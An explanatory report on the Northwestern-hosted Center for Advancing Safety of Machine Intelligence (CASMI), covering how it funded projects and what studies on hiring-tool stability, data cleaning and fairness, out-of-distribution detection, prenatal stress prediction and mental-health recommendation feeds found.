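# Research projects funded by Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI)

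## What is CASMI, and how did it choose the research it funded?

The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is a research hub at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois, that funds studies of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people and how their builders can prevent that harm. Kristian Hammond, a professor of computer science at Northwestern, directs it. The money comes from UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit safety-science organization that was still called Underwriters Laboratories in 2022. On 15 February 2022, it committed $7 million over three years through its Digital Safety Research Institute, according to UL Research Institutes' *Underwriters Laboratories and Northwestern University Launch Research Hub Supporting Safety, Equity* (2022). Northwestern hosts the hub, and the two organizations lead it jointly. Some later accounts date the launch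 to April 2022, when the opening ceremony took place.

The two organizations became partners before the center existed, starting the Machine Learning Impact Initiative in August 2020. Its purpose, according to UL Research Institutes' *Exploring the Impacts of Machine Learning With Northwestern University* (2020), was to develop a method for assessing how machine learning affects human health and safety. The field was new to UL. Its chief research officer, Christopher Cramer, told UIDP, a network for collaboration between universities and industry, that in such a case "an effective approach is to fund a partner" while the organization builds up its own staff.

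Nearly all the research concerns machine learning. A machine-learning model is a computer program that bases its answers on patterns in examples, called training data, instead of on rules a programmer wrote. A bank might train a model on records of past loans and use it to predict which new applicants will repay. If the records include few people from some group, the model may make more mistakes about that group. This is a problem of fairness, which is how evenly a model's errors or benefits fall on different groups of people.

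### The Evaluation Framework and the Research Roadmap

CASMI describes its mission as "operationalizing" safety, which means turning broad principles into procedures that engineers and evaluators can carry out. The founders thought that AI ethics already had plenty of principles. In *Separating facts and evaluation*, Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues (2022) cited a count of 96 efforts at ethical guidance since 2018 and argued that such guidance is mostly too general to act on, because a word like "fairness" means different things in different lines of work. Critiques of single systems are precise, but their lessons are hard to apply to other systems. Jenkins and colleagues proposed working between these two levels, on whole domains such as journalism, medicine or criminal justice.

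Their scheme is the Evaluation Framework, which dates from Hammond, Jenkins and colleagues' *A Framework for the Design and Evaluation of Machine Learning Applications* (2021). An evaluator who follows it begins by collecting facts about three parts of a system:

- Data: where the training data came from, whom they leave out, and how the developers cleaned and combined them. One example is a system for approving passport photos whose developers trained it only on white faces.
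- Algorithm: which features of the data the developers chose to use, how they trained and tested the model, how accurate it is, and how far an outsider can see how it reaches its answers.
- Interaction: what the system does for its users, whether they have the skill to judge its output or are likely to trust it too much, and what happens when the model cannot decide.

The evaluator judges the system only after that, by comparing those facts with the goals and values of the domain where people will use it. The same fact can be acceptable in one domain and not in another. A model that hands a case over to a human whenever its confidence is low may be fine for credit assessment but dangerous in a moving car. A model whose workings nobody can inspect may be harmless when it recommends advertisements, but in banking its opacity could be reason enough to reject it.

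Jenkins and colleagues grant that technical choices often have values built into them, which makes it hard to separate facts from values cleanly. They keep the phases apart because describing a system and judging it require different methods and different experts. This division of labour seems sound, though someone must still decide which facts are worth collecting, and that decision already depends on which harms the evaluator has in mind. The team tried out the scheme in workshops in November 2020 and June 2021.

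CASMI also used the Framework to set its research agenda. Evaluators who work through the Framework run into questions that existing methods cannot answer, such as whether a data set represents a population, or whether a model that keeps training is reinforcing its own predictions. CASMI combined these questions with problems that researchers had raised in workshops and conversations, and published the full list, called the Research Roadmap, as *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning Applications* (2022). CASMI says the list has about 200 questions. The August 2022 version has 193: 45 on data, 41 on algorithms, 41 on interaction, 58 on evaluation and 8 on policy and education.

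CASMI's questions about proxies are an example of how a gap became a research question. Developers often cannot measure what they want to predict, so they train a model on a proxy they can measure, such as health-care costs in place of health. Costs and health correlate fairly well across a whole population, but the correlation is much stronger for people with insurance. A model trained on costs therefore underestimates the needs of people who are under-insured or under-treated. CASMI asks whether researchers can develop ways to test a proxy on each subpopulation, and not just on average.

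It is hard to tell how much the Roadmap influenced the funding. It covers everything from the design of data-entry forms to public education, so almost any applied study of machine learning and people would fit somewhere in it. CASMI's list of funded projects also does not link them to the Roadmap's numbered questions.

### The first projects

There is no known record of an open competition for CASMI's first grants. CASMI says it made them in spring 2022 to projects at six universities. When it announced a later open call, CASMI (2022) named five universities that already had funding: New York University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of California, Santa Cruz, the University of Wisconsin and California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly). Northwestern is presumably the sixth.

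There is no public account of how CASMI chose these projects, but the Roadmap's authorship offers a partial clue. Hammond, Ryan Jenkins of Cal Poly, Leilani Gilpin of Santa Cruz and Sarah Loehr of Northwestern compiled its first version in October 2021, and Hammond, Jenkins and Gilpin each went on to lead a CASMI project. The center also had reason to hurry, because the two partners had said they wanted to fund projects and start sharing results within the first year. It would be normal for a new center to begin with the people who planned it, but an outsider cannot tell whether anyone independent reviewed this work before CASMI funded it.

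### The open call of 2022

CASMI chose its second group of projects through a public competition. It announced the call on 22 August 2022, held online information sessions on 30 and 31 August, and set a deadline of 26 September. According to its *Call for Proposals*, CASMI expected to make six to eight awards of $250,000 to $275,000 each, for work that would start in January 2023 and end no later than December 2024. Projects longer than one year had to show enough progress in the first year to receive funding for the second.

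Universities and research organizations anywhere in the world could apply, including Northwestern. An institution could submit any number of proposals, but each needed a single principal investigator, the researcher who leads a funded project and is responsible for it. Nobody could be principal investigator on more than one proposal.

CASMI invited work on all four parts of the Framework and particularly encouraged projects that would bring affected communities into the design and evaluation of AI. It also named four kinds of work that were less likely to win:

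- building a specific machine-learning system;
- theoretical research on ethics or responsibility;
- theoretical research on the formal properties of machine-learning systems;
- building or cleaning a data set for one particular use.

These exclusions probably did more than the Roadmap to determine which projects could be considered for funding. They ruled out much of what computer scientists and philosophers usually propose, and left room for methods and studies that other people could put into practice.

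CASMI's staff first checked each proposal for eligibility and completeness. An advisory panel then reviewed the eligible ones and recommended some for funding, mainly on five criteria:

- the intellectual merit of the proposal;
- the importance or urgency of the problem;
- the broader impact of the work, including its approach to diversity and to affected communities;
- the connection to CASMI's mission, with evidence that the work would bring safe AI closer to practice;
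- the likelihood of success and of useful deliverables.

CASMI's executive committee, rather than the panel, chose the final set of proposals. Its aims beyond the merit of individual proposals included widening the network of researchers and spreading projects across the research agenda. A strong proposal could therefore lose to a weaker one that filled a gap. The call did not name the panel's members or give weights for the criteria.

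Winners had full autonomy in running their projects, but had to send the executive committee a progress report every quarter and periodically update a Governance Advisory Committee, on which each participating institution has a seat. CASMI also expected them to attend its workshops twice a year and wanted them to make data, code and other products public as far as possible.

CASMI made the awards in November 2022. It gave a total of $2.2 million to eight projects, the most it had planned to fund, across seven institutions, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. Northwestern teams lead three of the eight. The seven institutions include the University of Amsterdam, whose Natali Helberger co-leads a project based at Northwestern.

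The $2.2 million total is exactly eight times the maximum award of $275,000, so either every project received the maximum or the total is a ceiling and the real sum is somewhat lower. Northwestern Engineering said each project was eligible for "up to" $275,000 and gave no individual figures. It also didn't give the number of applicants, so outsiders can't tell how competitive the call was. At $2.2 million, the open call accounts for a little under a third of UL's original commitment. The rest had to cover the initial projects, the workshops and the running of the center, and neither partner gave a breakdown in its announcements.

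### PRIME, and what came after

A third route to funding is PRIME, which brings collaborators from different institutions to Northwestern for short projects, each aimed at a specific result on one open question. PRIME has no deadline or published criteria, and CASMI asks people with an idea or a possible team to get in touch. CASMI lists three PRIME projects but doesn't say how much funding they received or why it chose them. Of CASMI's three routes, only the open call has public selection rules.

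CASMI does not seem to have held a second open call. It marks the first as completed and closed, and as of July 2026 the newest item in its *News* was from December 2024. The projects from the open call were due to finish by the end of that month, and UL's three-year commitment would have run out two months later. Activity probably wound down as the original funding ran out, but neither partner appears to have announced a closure, a renewal or any later awards, and CASMI's website still described the center in the present tense in mid-2026. In May 2026 UL Research Institutes announced a grants programme with Northwestern for sustainable communities, so the wider partnership continues in another field.

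CASMI won a Chicago Innovation Award in November 2024, one of the last events on record. It was one of 22 organizations chosen from 350 nominations, and its funder, UL Research Institutes, helped sponsor the award, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence Honored with 2024 Chicago Innovation* (2024).

### The 17 projects

CASMI's *Projects* has 18 entries, but two projects appear twice because they belong to two parts of the Framework. PRIME adds one more project, led by Jim Guszcza and Hammond, for a total of 17. The entries are in four lists that follow the order of the Framework, and the last column of the table is inferred from that order. The route is also inferred for one project, Hammond's policing project. It was not among the open call winners or the PRIME projects, so it most likely belongs to the initial group.

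| Project | Leader | Institution | Route | Part of Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing, Understanding, and Fixing Data Biases for Trusted Data Science | Romila Pradhan | Purdue | Open call | Data |
| Incorporating Stability Objectives into the Design of Data-Intensive Pipelines | Julia Stoyanovich | New York University | Initial group | Data |
| A Practical Global Provenance System for Responsible Data Handling | Michael Cafarella | MIT | Initial group | Data |
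| Adversarial Examples to Test Explanation Robustness | Leilani Gilpin | UC Santa Cruz | Initial group | Algorithm |
| Understanding and Reducing Safety Risks of Learning with Large Pre-Trained Models | Sharon Li | Wisconsin–Madison | Open call | Algorithm |
| Human-AI Tools for Expressing Human Situations and Contexts to Machines | Haoqi Zhang, Darren Gergle | Northwestern | Open call | Algorithm; interaction |
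| Co-Designing Patient-Facing Machine Learning for Prenatal Stress Reduction | Maia Jacobs, Nabil Alshurafa | Northwestern | Open call | Interaction |
| Dark Patterns in AI-Enabled Consumer Experiences | David Choffnes, Christo Wilson | Northeastern | Open call | Interaction |
| Safe and Compassionate ML Recommendations for People with Mental Illnesses | Stevie Chancellor | Minnesota | Open call | Interaction |
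| Towards Contextualized Road Safety Conditions | Jacob Thebault-Spieker | Wisconsin–Madison | Initial group | Interaction |
| Formal Specifications for Assistive Robotics | Brenna Argall | Northwestern | PRIME | Interaction |
| Intelligent Tutoring System for Non-Native, Low-Literacy Individuals | Francisco Iacobelli | Northeastern Illinois; Northwestern | PRIME | Interaction |
| Supporting Effective AI-Augmented Decision-Making in Social Contexts | Kenneth Holstein | Carnegie Mellon | Open call | Interaction; evaluation |
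| Anticipating AI Impact in a Diverse Society | Nicholas Diakopoulos, Natali Helberger | Northwestern; Amsterdam | Open call | Evaluation |
| Evaluation Framework Refinement in Predictive Policing | Kristian Hammond | Northwestern | Initial group | Evaluation |
| Exploring Methods for Impact Quantification | Ryan Jenkins | Cal Poly | Initial group | Evaluation |
| The Impact of Human Decision Architecture on the Design of Intelligent Systems | Jim Guszcza, Kristian Hammond | Stanford; Northwestern | PRIME | Not assigned |

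Eight of the 17 projects are about interaction, although the Roadmap has more questions about evaluation than about anything else. Seven projects have at least one leader at Northwestern, which hosts CASMI.

CASMI has honoured some work it did not fund. In January 2024 it gave its first AI Incidents and Best Practices Paper Award to three Purdue researchers, Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who had built a database of political deepfakes. The award was for a finished paper, and the database is not a CASMI project.

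Papers by CASMI grant holders need more care because researchers usually have several sources of funding at once, and even a paper on a CASMI-like topic may have been funded entirely by others. This report therefore counts a paper as a result of a grant only if its acknowledgements or a CASMI page link it to that grant. Otherwise the connection is unconfirmed, even if the topic and dates fit.

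## What did the projects on data and models find?

Six of the 17 projects deal mainly with the data that go into AI systems or the models that developers train on them. The best-documented results come from Julia Stoyanovich's team at New York University and Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. CASMI and Northwestern have announced much less about the other four.

### Personality tests for job applicants

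Stoyanovich's project is about stability, the degree to which a model's output stays the same when its data or input changes in ways that should not matter. Her team tested the stability of two products that employers use to screen job applicants, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both use the text of a résumé or LinkedIn profile to score an applicant on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the four traits in a commercial personality test called DiSC. Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits that academic psychologists use. An employer can then rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal candidate. DiSC's website advises against using its scores to screen people before hiring.

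In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea and colleagues had no access to the models or their training data, so they looked at whether the scores were reliable, which outsiders can check. A test that gives the same person very different scores for trivial reasons can't be measuring a lasting trait. But a consistent test can still be wrong, so passing this kind of audit doesn't show that a product is valid.

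The team recruited 94 graduate students at New York University, nearly all of whom supplied a résumé and a LinkedIn profile. Between November 2020 and September 2021, it scored them repeatedly, changing one thing at a time as far as possible. The subscriptions it used cost about $3,000. The team compared the scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the applicants in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Following a standard text on psychological testing, it treated 0.90 as the bare minimum and 0.95 as desirable. The table gives the correlations for the least and most stable traits.

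| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23–0.53 | 0.09–0.39 |
| Same résumé, scored again at once | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same résumé, scored again after 31 days | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53–0.87 | 0.22–0.77 |

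Both products gave inconsistent scores when the team replaced a person's résumé with their LinkedIn profile, although both vendors let employers compare applicants across the two sources. The time between scorings does not explain the inconsistency. Crystal scored both sources on the same day. Humantic AI's scores in the table are four months apart, but the team also compared scores from the same period for 27 students whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. Those correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30, roughly what chance would produce.

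When the team submitted a PDF instead of plain text, Crystal's steadiness scores for two students rose from about 30 to about 60, while its scores for two others fell by about half. The median barely changed, so comparing only averages would not have shown the problem.

Humantic AI had trouble with LinkedIn links because its software tied an email address to a LinkedIn link when both appeared in a document, then returned the same profile for any later document with that address. In one case it tied a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a person the student had listed as a reference. The researchers could also change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a linked résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". The company's opt-out form did not seem to work.

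Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. The comparison of résumés with LinkedIn profiles supports this well, at least for the versions on sale in 2020 and 2021. The comparison over several months is weaker evidence, since people edit their profiles. All the students were in technical fields, and the team did not examine match scores or hiring decisions, so the audit can't show whether the tools discriminate or keep anyone from getting a job. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The team declined because it wanted to stay independent, and couldn't rule out that the company changed its model afterwards.

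The funding statement in *An External Stability Audit Framework* (2022) lists CASMI alongside the National Science Foundation and New York University, so the study counts as a result of the grant. But the experiments ended in September 2021, and the team posted the preprint about three weeks before the center launched. Unless UL had supported the team earlier, the grant can only have paid for later work on the paper.

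### Automated data cleaning

In May 2023 CASMI reported that a common machine-learning technique, meant to improve accuracy, was more likely to worsen fairness for historically disadvantaged groups. It was very probably describing a study of automated data cleaning by Shubha Guha and Sebastian Schelter of the University of Amsterdam, with Falaah Arif Khan and Stoyanovich of New York University. The abstract of their 2023 conference paper, *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, states a very similar conclusion, and the journal version by Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) credits CASMI for funding.

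Companies that retrain their models every night can't correct errors in the data by hand, so they use software that, for example, replaces a missing income with the average income. Guha and colleagues first asked whether errors are more common in records about disadvantaged groups. They ran standard tools for detecting errors on five public data sets about income, credit and heart disease, and compared groups by sex, race and age. Missing values were more common for the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons. Outliers (unusually high or low values) showed no consistent pattern. In most comparisons, the tools flagged labels as wrong more often in the privileged group.

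That does not settle the question, because the detectors may be worse at finding errors in records about minorities, and nobody has a corrected version of these data sets to check them against.

The team then trained models on cleaned and uncleaned versions of the data, 26,400 models in all, and compared their fairness on three measures. For a bank that uses a model to approve loans, the measures mean:

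- Predictive parity: among the people the model approves, the same share of each group would repay.
- Equal opportunity: among the people who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group.
- Demographic parity: the model approves the same share of each group, whoever would repay.

The next table shows how often cleaning made a statistically significant difference, out of all the combinations of data set, group, model and cleaning method that the team tried. "Single" comparisons divide people by one attribute, such as sex. "Combined" comparisons use two, as when comparing white men with Black women.

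| Repair | Comparison | Measure | Fairer | Less fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Single | Predictive parity | 30.6% | 22.2% |
| Missing values | Single | Equal opportunity | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| Missing values | Single | Demographic parity | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Missing values | Combined | Predictive parity | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Missing values | Combined | Equal opportunity | 27.8% | 22.2% |
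| Missing values | Combined | Demographic parity | 22.2% | 38.9% |
| Outliers | Single | Equal opportunity | 3.7% | 48.7% |
| Outliers | Combined | Predictive parity | 21.3% | 16.7% |

Outlier repair had the worst results. It rarely improved equal opportunity, often worsened it, and lowered accuracy in nearly half of all cases. Filling in missing values rarely hurt accuracy, but in single comparisons it was more than twice as likely to worsen equal opportunity as to improve it. A lender that cleaned its data this way could turn away more creditworthy people from the disadvantaged group. Changing labels that looked wrong raised accuracy in most cases, and in single comparisons it tended to improve equal opportunity but worsen predictive parity.

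Oddly, filling in missing values looks much better in the combined comparisons. This may be partly because the comparisons cover different people. The combined analysis leaves out one of the credit data sets and everyone who is privileged in one respect and disadvantaged in the other.

Most models can't process missing values, so even for the "uncleaned" baseline, the team removed incomplete records from the training data and filled in the gaps in the test data. The experiment therefore compares two ways of handling missing values. The percentages also show only how often fairness changed, not by how much. CASMI's summary is reasonable as a warning, but a developer would still have to test a particular cleaning method on the groups and the fairness measure that matter for the task.

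### Tracing faults back to their source

Romila Pradhan's project at Purdue aims to find which records cause unfairness, which would help if cleaning all the data in the same way is risky. Her team studies random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers Investigating Popular Predictor Tool, Working to Mitigate Bias in Data* (2023), the team was working with data from fields such as finance and criminal justice. Pradhan described models that did well in training but could favour one gender or race on new data, and said she wanted to trace the bias back through each step to the training data.

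The most direct way to test a suspect set of records is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. Suppose a lender's model rejects 20% of creditworthy women and 10% of creditworthy men. If the gap falls from ten percentage points to two when a developer leaves out one branch's records, those records are worth examining more closely. A large data set has far more subsets than anyone could test by retraining, so a practical method needs a shortcut. Northwestern's article was a progress report and doesn't include test results, the shortcut Pradhan uses or how well that shortcut identifies the responsible records.

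A developer who finds suspicious records still has to learn where they came from. Michael Cafarella's project at MIT is about provenance, the record of a data set's origin and of what people have done to it since. Guha and colleagues lacked such a record for a well-known German credit data set. According to its documentation, more than 96% of the people in it are foreign workers, which is probably a mistake, and the team dropped that column because its meaning was unclear. CASMI lists only the leader of Cafarella's project and its title, which refers to a "practical global provenance system", and CASMI's news archive has no item on the work.

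### Fairness and chance

Even with sound data, a model's decision about a person can depend on chance. Two models trained the same way on slightly different samples may disagree about the same applicant. Statisticians call this variance. Stoyanovich, Arif Khan and Denys Herasymuk studied how it relates to fairness in their 2023 paper *On Fairness and Stability*.

The team's later work measures variance by label stability. *VirnyFlow* (Herasymuk, Protsiv and Stoyanovich, 2025) trains 50 models on random samples of the same training data and counts how many give a person a positive answer and how many a negative one. Label stability is the difference between the two counts, divided by 50. If 45 models approve a loan and 5 reject it, label stability is 40/50, or 0.8. If they split 25 to 25, it is 0, and the decision depends on which sample the developer used.

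Researchers disagree about how much unfairness is due to variance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) makes the strong claim that variance causes much of the observed unfairness, because models never make confident predictions for large parts of the common data sets. Part of its evidence is that predictions became fair after the researchers combined many models into one. It describes a paper by "Khan et al.", probably the 2023 paper by Stoyanovich's team, as a concurrent study of the same problem that makes a less strong claim. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), which has no known link to CASMI, treats fairness itself as a form of stability.

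VirnyFlow is software that helps developers act on such measures. A developer chooses several goals, such as accuracy, stability and a small gap between groups, and gives each a weight. The software then searches for the combination of data preparation and model that best meets them. On a data set about public health insurance, it cut the gap between racial groups in the share of people with a positive prediction from about 0.18 to 0.07, while F1, a common measure of accuracy, fell from 0.63 to 0.60. VirnyFlow's fairer result is unsurprising, because the two rival systems optimized F1 alone. The evidence on stability is weaker. On a small diabetes data set, VirnyFlow scored 0.908 against 0.904 for one rival, a difference well within the variation between runs.

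The main text of VirnyFlow's first version does not credit CASMI, so its connection to the grant is unconfirmed. Herasymuk and Nazar Protsiv are at Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv. In July 2023 CASMI wrote about two other Ukrainian researchers, Tetiana Zakharchenko, a senior lecturer at the same university, and Nazarii Drushchak, a graduate student, who had continued to study fairness and accuracy in AI through wartime blackouts. The shared university suggests that they too worked with Stoyanovich.

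### Recognizing unfamiliar text

A model is also less reliable on out-of-distribution data, or inputs unlike its training data. Sharon Li's project is about how this risk arises in transfer learning, when a developer adapts a large pre-trained model such as Google's BERT to a narrower task. When the project began, Northwestern Engineering reported that Li planned to measure how unfairness and out-of-distribution risks carry over to the adapted model, then design training methods that reduce them.

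A language model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content usually get similar numbers. To catch unfamiliar inputs, a developer can treat the numbers as coordinates and measure how far a new text lies from the training texts.

Suppose a bank's customer-service model represented each text with only two numbers, and three training questions about bank cards were at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). A new question about a lost card is at (2, 2), a distance of 1 from the nearest training question. A question about a skin rash is at (5, 5), and its distance from the nearest training question, at (2, 1), is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the bank sets a distance limit of 2, the model answers the first question and passes the second to a person. Real representations have hundreds of numbers or more, and developers choose the limit by checking how many ordinary questions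 it would wrongly flag.

In July 2023 CASMI publicized a "simple and effective" way for language models to identify unknown and anomalous data, from the paper *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* by Rheeya Uppaal, Junjie Hu and Li (Northwestern University, *Study Finds Simple Method Can Improve Safety for Language Models*, 2023). The method is simple because the developer can skip fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to its task, and use the pre-trained model as it is.

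According to the paper's subtitle, pre-trained models are "near perfect" at detecting out-of-domain text, which comes from a different subject area or kind of source, like the question about the rash. A question about a type of account the bank doesn't offer would be much harder to catch, because it would resemble ordinary banking questions.

The 2023 result alone also doesn't show that the method works for the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026. A distance check needs a well-defined set of familiar texts to measure from, and there is no obvious set for a chatbot that people ask about almost anything. Developers also need access to the model's representations, which companies with closed models often don't provide. The finding is most useful for narrow applications where the developer controls the model.

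### Stress tests and road data

Leilani Gilpin's project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, uses adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, to test explanations of a model's answers. Researchers mostly use them to test the answers themselves. If a car's software attributes a sudden stop to a pedestrian, changing a few pixels of sky should not make it attribute the stop to a traffic light instead. An explanation that changes so easily is of little use to an engineer or a crash investigator.

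In October 2022 CASMI announced DANGER, a framework that generates dynamic stress tests for safety-critical systems. This is presumably the 2022 framework that Northwestern Engineering later mentioned for improving stress tests of autonomous vehicles. It most likely came from Gilpin's project, the only one in the initial group about adversarial testing. Generated tests can help because dangerous situations are rare in recordings of ordinary driving, so a system can do well on those recordings and still fail when a child runs into the road. But the generated scenes have to resemble dangers that really occur, or engineers will spend their time fixing failures that don't matter.

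Jacob Thebault-Spieker's project at Wisconsin–Madison studies data about roads. In November 2022 CASMI reported that its researchers had found differences between urban and rural areas in crowd-sourced and other geographic data, and Northwestern Engineering described a project that identified gaps in road-safety data by comparing the two. Both descriptions fit Thebault-Spieker's project. Crowd-sourced data depend on people's reports, so a road with little traffic will tend to have few reports, however dangerous it is. Navigation software that treated a lack of reports as a sign of safety could send drivers down a more dangerous road.

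## What did the projects on health, disability and everyday technology find?

Six CASMI projects study people who use AI systems or may soon have to. Two have produced papers that credit CASMI. Maia Jacobs and Nabil Alshurafa's team at Northwestern asked pregnant people about software that predicts stress, and Stevie Chancellor's team at the University of Minnesota asked people with mental illnesses how they look for information online. Both teams involved the people affected, as the open call had encouraged. They learned a good deal about what those people want, but neither team is known to have shown that software designed around those wishes works better. The other four projects are known mainly from their stated aims and CASMI's short announcements.

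### Predicting stress in pregnancy

High stress in pregnancy is a risk factor for postpartum depression and for complications such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful habits of thought, can reduce this stress, but the most stressed people tend to miss part of the course. Jacobs and Alshurafa want to reach them between sessions through their phones. According to Northwestern Engineering, the project covers predicting the next day's stress, explaining it and recommending an exercise.

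The system for predicting stress existed before the grant. The user wears a sensor that resembles an adhesive bandage and records heart activity and movement. The user also answers short phone surveys about how stressed they feel. One model uses the surveys to predict whether the user will feel stressed over the next day. Another uses the sensor data to predict physical stress, which shows in signs such as a raised heart rate. The models need at least eight hours of sensor data and answers to a fifth of the surveys.

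Ng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Next-Day Perceived and Physiological Stress of Pregnant Women*, developed the models with 16 women taking a 12-week course of therapy. The models were right about felt stress 74.4% of the time and about physical stress 83.6% of the time, according to Ulloa, Kamali and colleagues, in *I Don’t Like Being Told Just What to Do* (2026). Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many days were stressful. If 80% of days were calm, a program that always predicted a calm day would be right 80% of the time. The wider research programme collected data from 100 pregnant women, according to Northwestern University's *Patient-Focused AI System Seeks to Reduce Stress during Pregnancy* (2023), but 16 women is a small sample for developing a tool for pregnant people in general.

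CASMI's grant funded research on how to present these predictions to patients. Jacobs told Northwestern University that developers of medical software have worked with clinicians more often than with patients, and that patients are often unaware of the software's role in their care. Her team used co-design, in which a product's future users help design it. In the summer of 2023, Ulloa and colleagues recruited 20 hospital patients who were pregnant or had given birth within the past week. Each took part in an online session of about an hour. The researchers acknowledge funding from CASMI, UL and the National Science Foundation.

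The researchers showed every participant the same five storyboards instead of a working app. The storyboards were picture stories about a pregnant woman called Aria and a program called LUCA that sends her text messages. In one, LUCA suggests a mindfulness exercise, and Aria can answer "Yes", "No" or "Why?". The researchers asked what the participant would do in Aria's place, then showed some possible designs and asked for criticism.

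Participants liked the idea of a prediction, partly because pregnancy felt uncertain. But LUCA usually recommended exercises as helpful without giving a forecast, because the team worried that predicting a stressful day might make people anxious and so make the prediction come true. The study therefore offers little evidence about how people would react to a blunt warning.

For the explanation, participants compared three types:

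- Global: how LUCA makes recommendations for everyone.
- Local: why it made this recommendation to this person, for example because their heart rate had been high for an hour.
- Counterfactual: what would have led to a different result, such as a walk the day before.

Participants strongly preferred local explanations. They also wanted to know why the exercise should work and what it would do for them in the long run. One participant would probably trust LUCA's advice if it came directly from their own stress monitor. Such trust is risky because a message can quote someone's heart rate correctly and still contain a wrong prediction. The study didn't test whether explanations help people notice such mistakes.

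Participants wanted to fit the exercise around work and children. One would do it in the evening after her son's bath, and another before her children woke up. Ulloa and colleagues suggest a "snooze" button, though they point out that a postponed exercise may be less effective.

Participants also wanted a way to disagree with LUCA. Suppose it suggests an exercise to two women, one who is bathing her son and one who feels calm, and both ignore the message. A program that learns from its users would record both responses as refusals, even though the first message came at a bad time and the second was based on a wrong prediction. A "Disagree" button would let the program distinguish the two cases.

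Participants were generally willing to share more data than the models need if they got more personal advice, but several wanted to know who else would see their data. All the participants lived in a state that had preserved reproductive choice after the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022. People in other states may be more cautious about recording a pregnancy in an app.

The group was also unusually well off, with 45% reporting an income above $200,000, and the study excluded people with severe mental illness. Every storyboard assumed a program that predicts stress, so the results are more useful for designing such a program than for judging whether pregnant people need one.

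The team has continued its work since the grant period ended. In July 2026 it was building a working app with the features participants had asked for, according to Northwestern University's *Patients Demand More from AI Health Tools than Just Answers* (2026). The team plans to test the app in people's daily lives and eventually in a large randomized trial. The app's effect on stress will be unknown until then.

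### Mental illness and recommended content

Chancellor's project is about the systems that choose what people see on social media. *The Users Aren't Alright* (2022), an earlier paper from her group, argues that such systems can spread dangerous behaviours to people with mental illnesses. The systems learn from users' past behaviour, and their developers usually judge them by measures such as the share of recommendations that people click on, which don't measure safety. Checking each item separately isn't enough, because two items that are harmless alone may be dangerous together.

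Chancellor planned to find out what makes recommendations helpful or harmful to people with mental illnesses, then to build and evaluate a system that makes "safer and more compassionate" ones. *Seeking in Cycles* (Milton, Maestre and colleagues, 2024), the main published result so far, concerns the first half of that plan. It reports interviews with 17 people about how they look for information on their own mental health. UL paid for part of the study through CASMI, although the interviews began in October 2022, a month before CASMI made the award.

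The participants went back and forth between search engines and social media. Some began by googling their symptoms. The clinical lists they found didn't describe what the symptoms feel like, so they turned to TikTok, Instagram or Reddit for personal stories. Others weren't looking for anything when TikTok showed them a video about a disorder. From such videos they learned terms they could look up, like "time blindness", a poor sense of passing time. One participant would note a condition mentioned on TikTok, read its symptoms on Google and watch the video again to see if they matched. Most participants let their feeds keep showing them more information after they had an answer.

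Participants went back to Google partly to check facts, but their checks were often weak. They paid more attention to a page's design, rank and author's credentials than to the information itself, and they grew more confident when they saw a claim repeated. A feed tends to show people more of what they have already watched, so seeing a claim repeated there is poor evidence that it is true.

People also had other problems with the cycle. They had trouble finding out which therapists would suit them, and one person who read about worse cases felt "almost encouraged to get worse". Another searched for symptoms so obsessively that their stress became self-reinforcing. Some participants welcomed the crisis hotlines that platforms display, but the display made one person wonder whether others were worried about them.

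Milton and colleagues propose letting users set rules in advance. For example, a user could ask a platform to hide posts tagged #anxiety for seven days once they have spent more than three hours on such posts in a week. The researchers acknowledge that a platform might have to collect more data about people's mental health to do this.

The participants were 18 to 33 years old, and nearly half had at least a master's degree. The team recruited many of them through social media, so the study shows how the cycle works but can't show how common it is. Google also supported the research with an unrestricted gift, and two of the five authors worked there. These ties deserve some weight because the study found that participants considered Google's results more credible than social media.

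In a later study, *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven workshops between March and July 2024 with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. Participants described their experiences and then designed an ideal platform using craft supplies or an online whiteboard.

The paper's central idea is "entanglement", meaning that people can't clearly connect what they do on a platform with what their feed shows them and how it makes them feel. Participants thought platforms treat the time spent on a video as a sign of interest, even when the viewer is too angry or upset to look away. They also complained that buttons for rejecting content did nothing, and one had blocked something about seven times and still saw it. The participants' designs let users tell the platform why they had engaged with a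 post, limit how much they watched, and control the feed directly.

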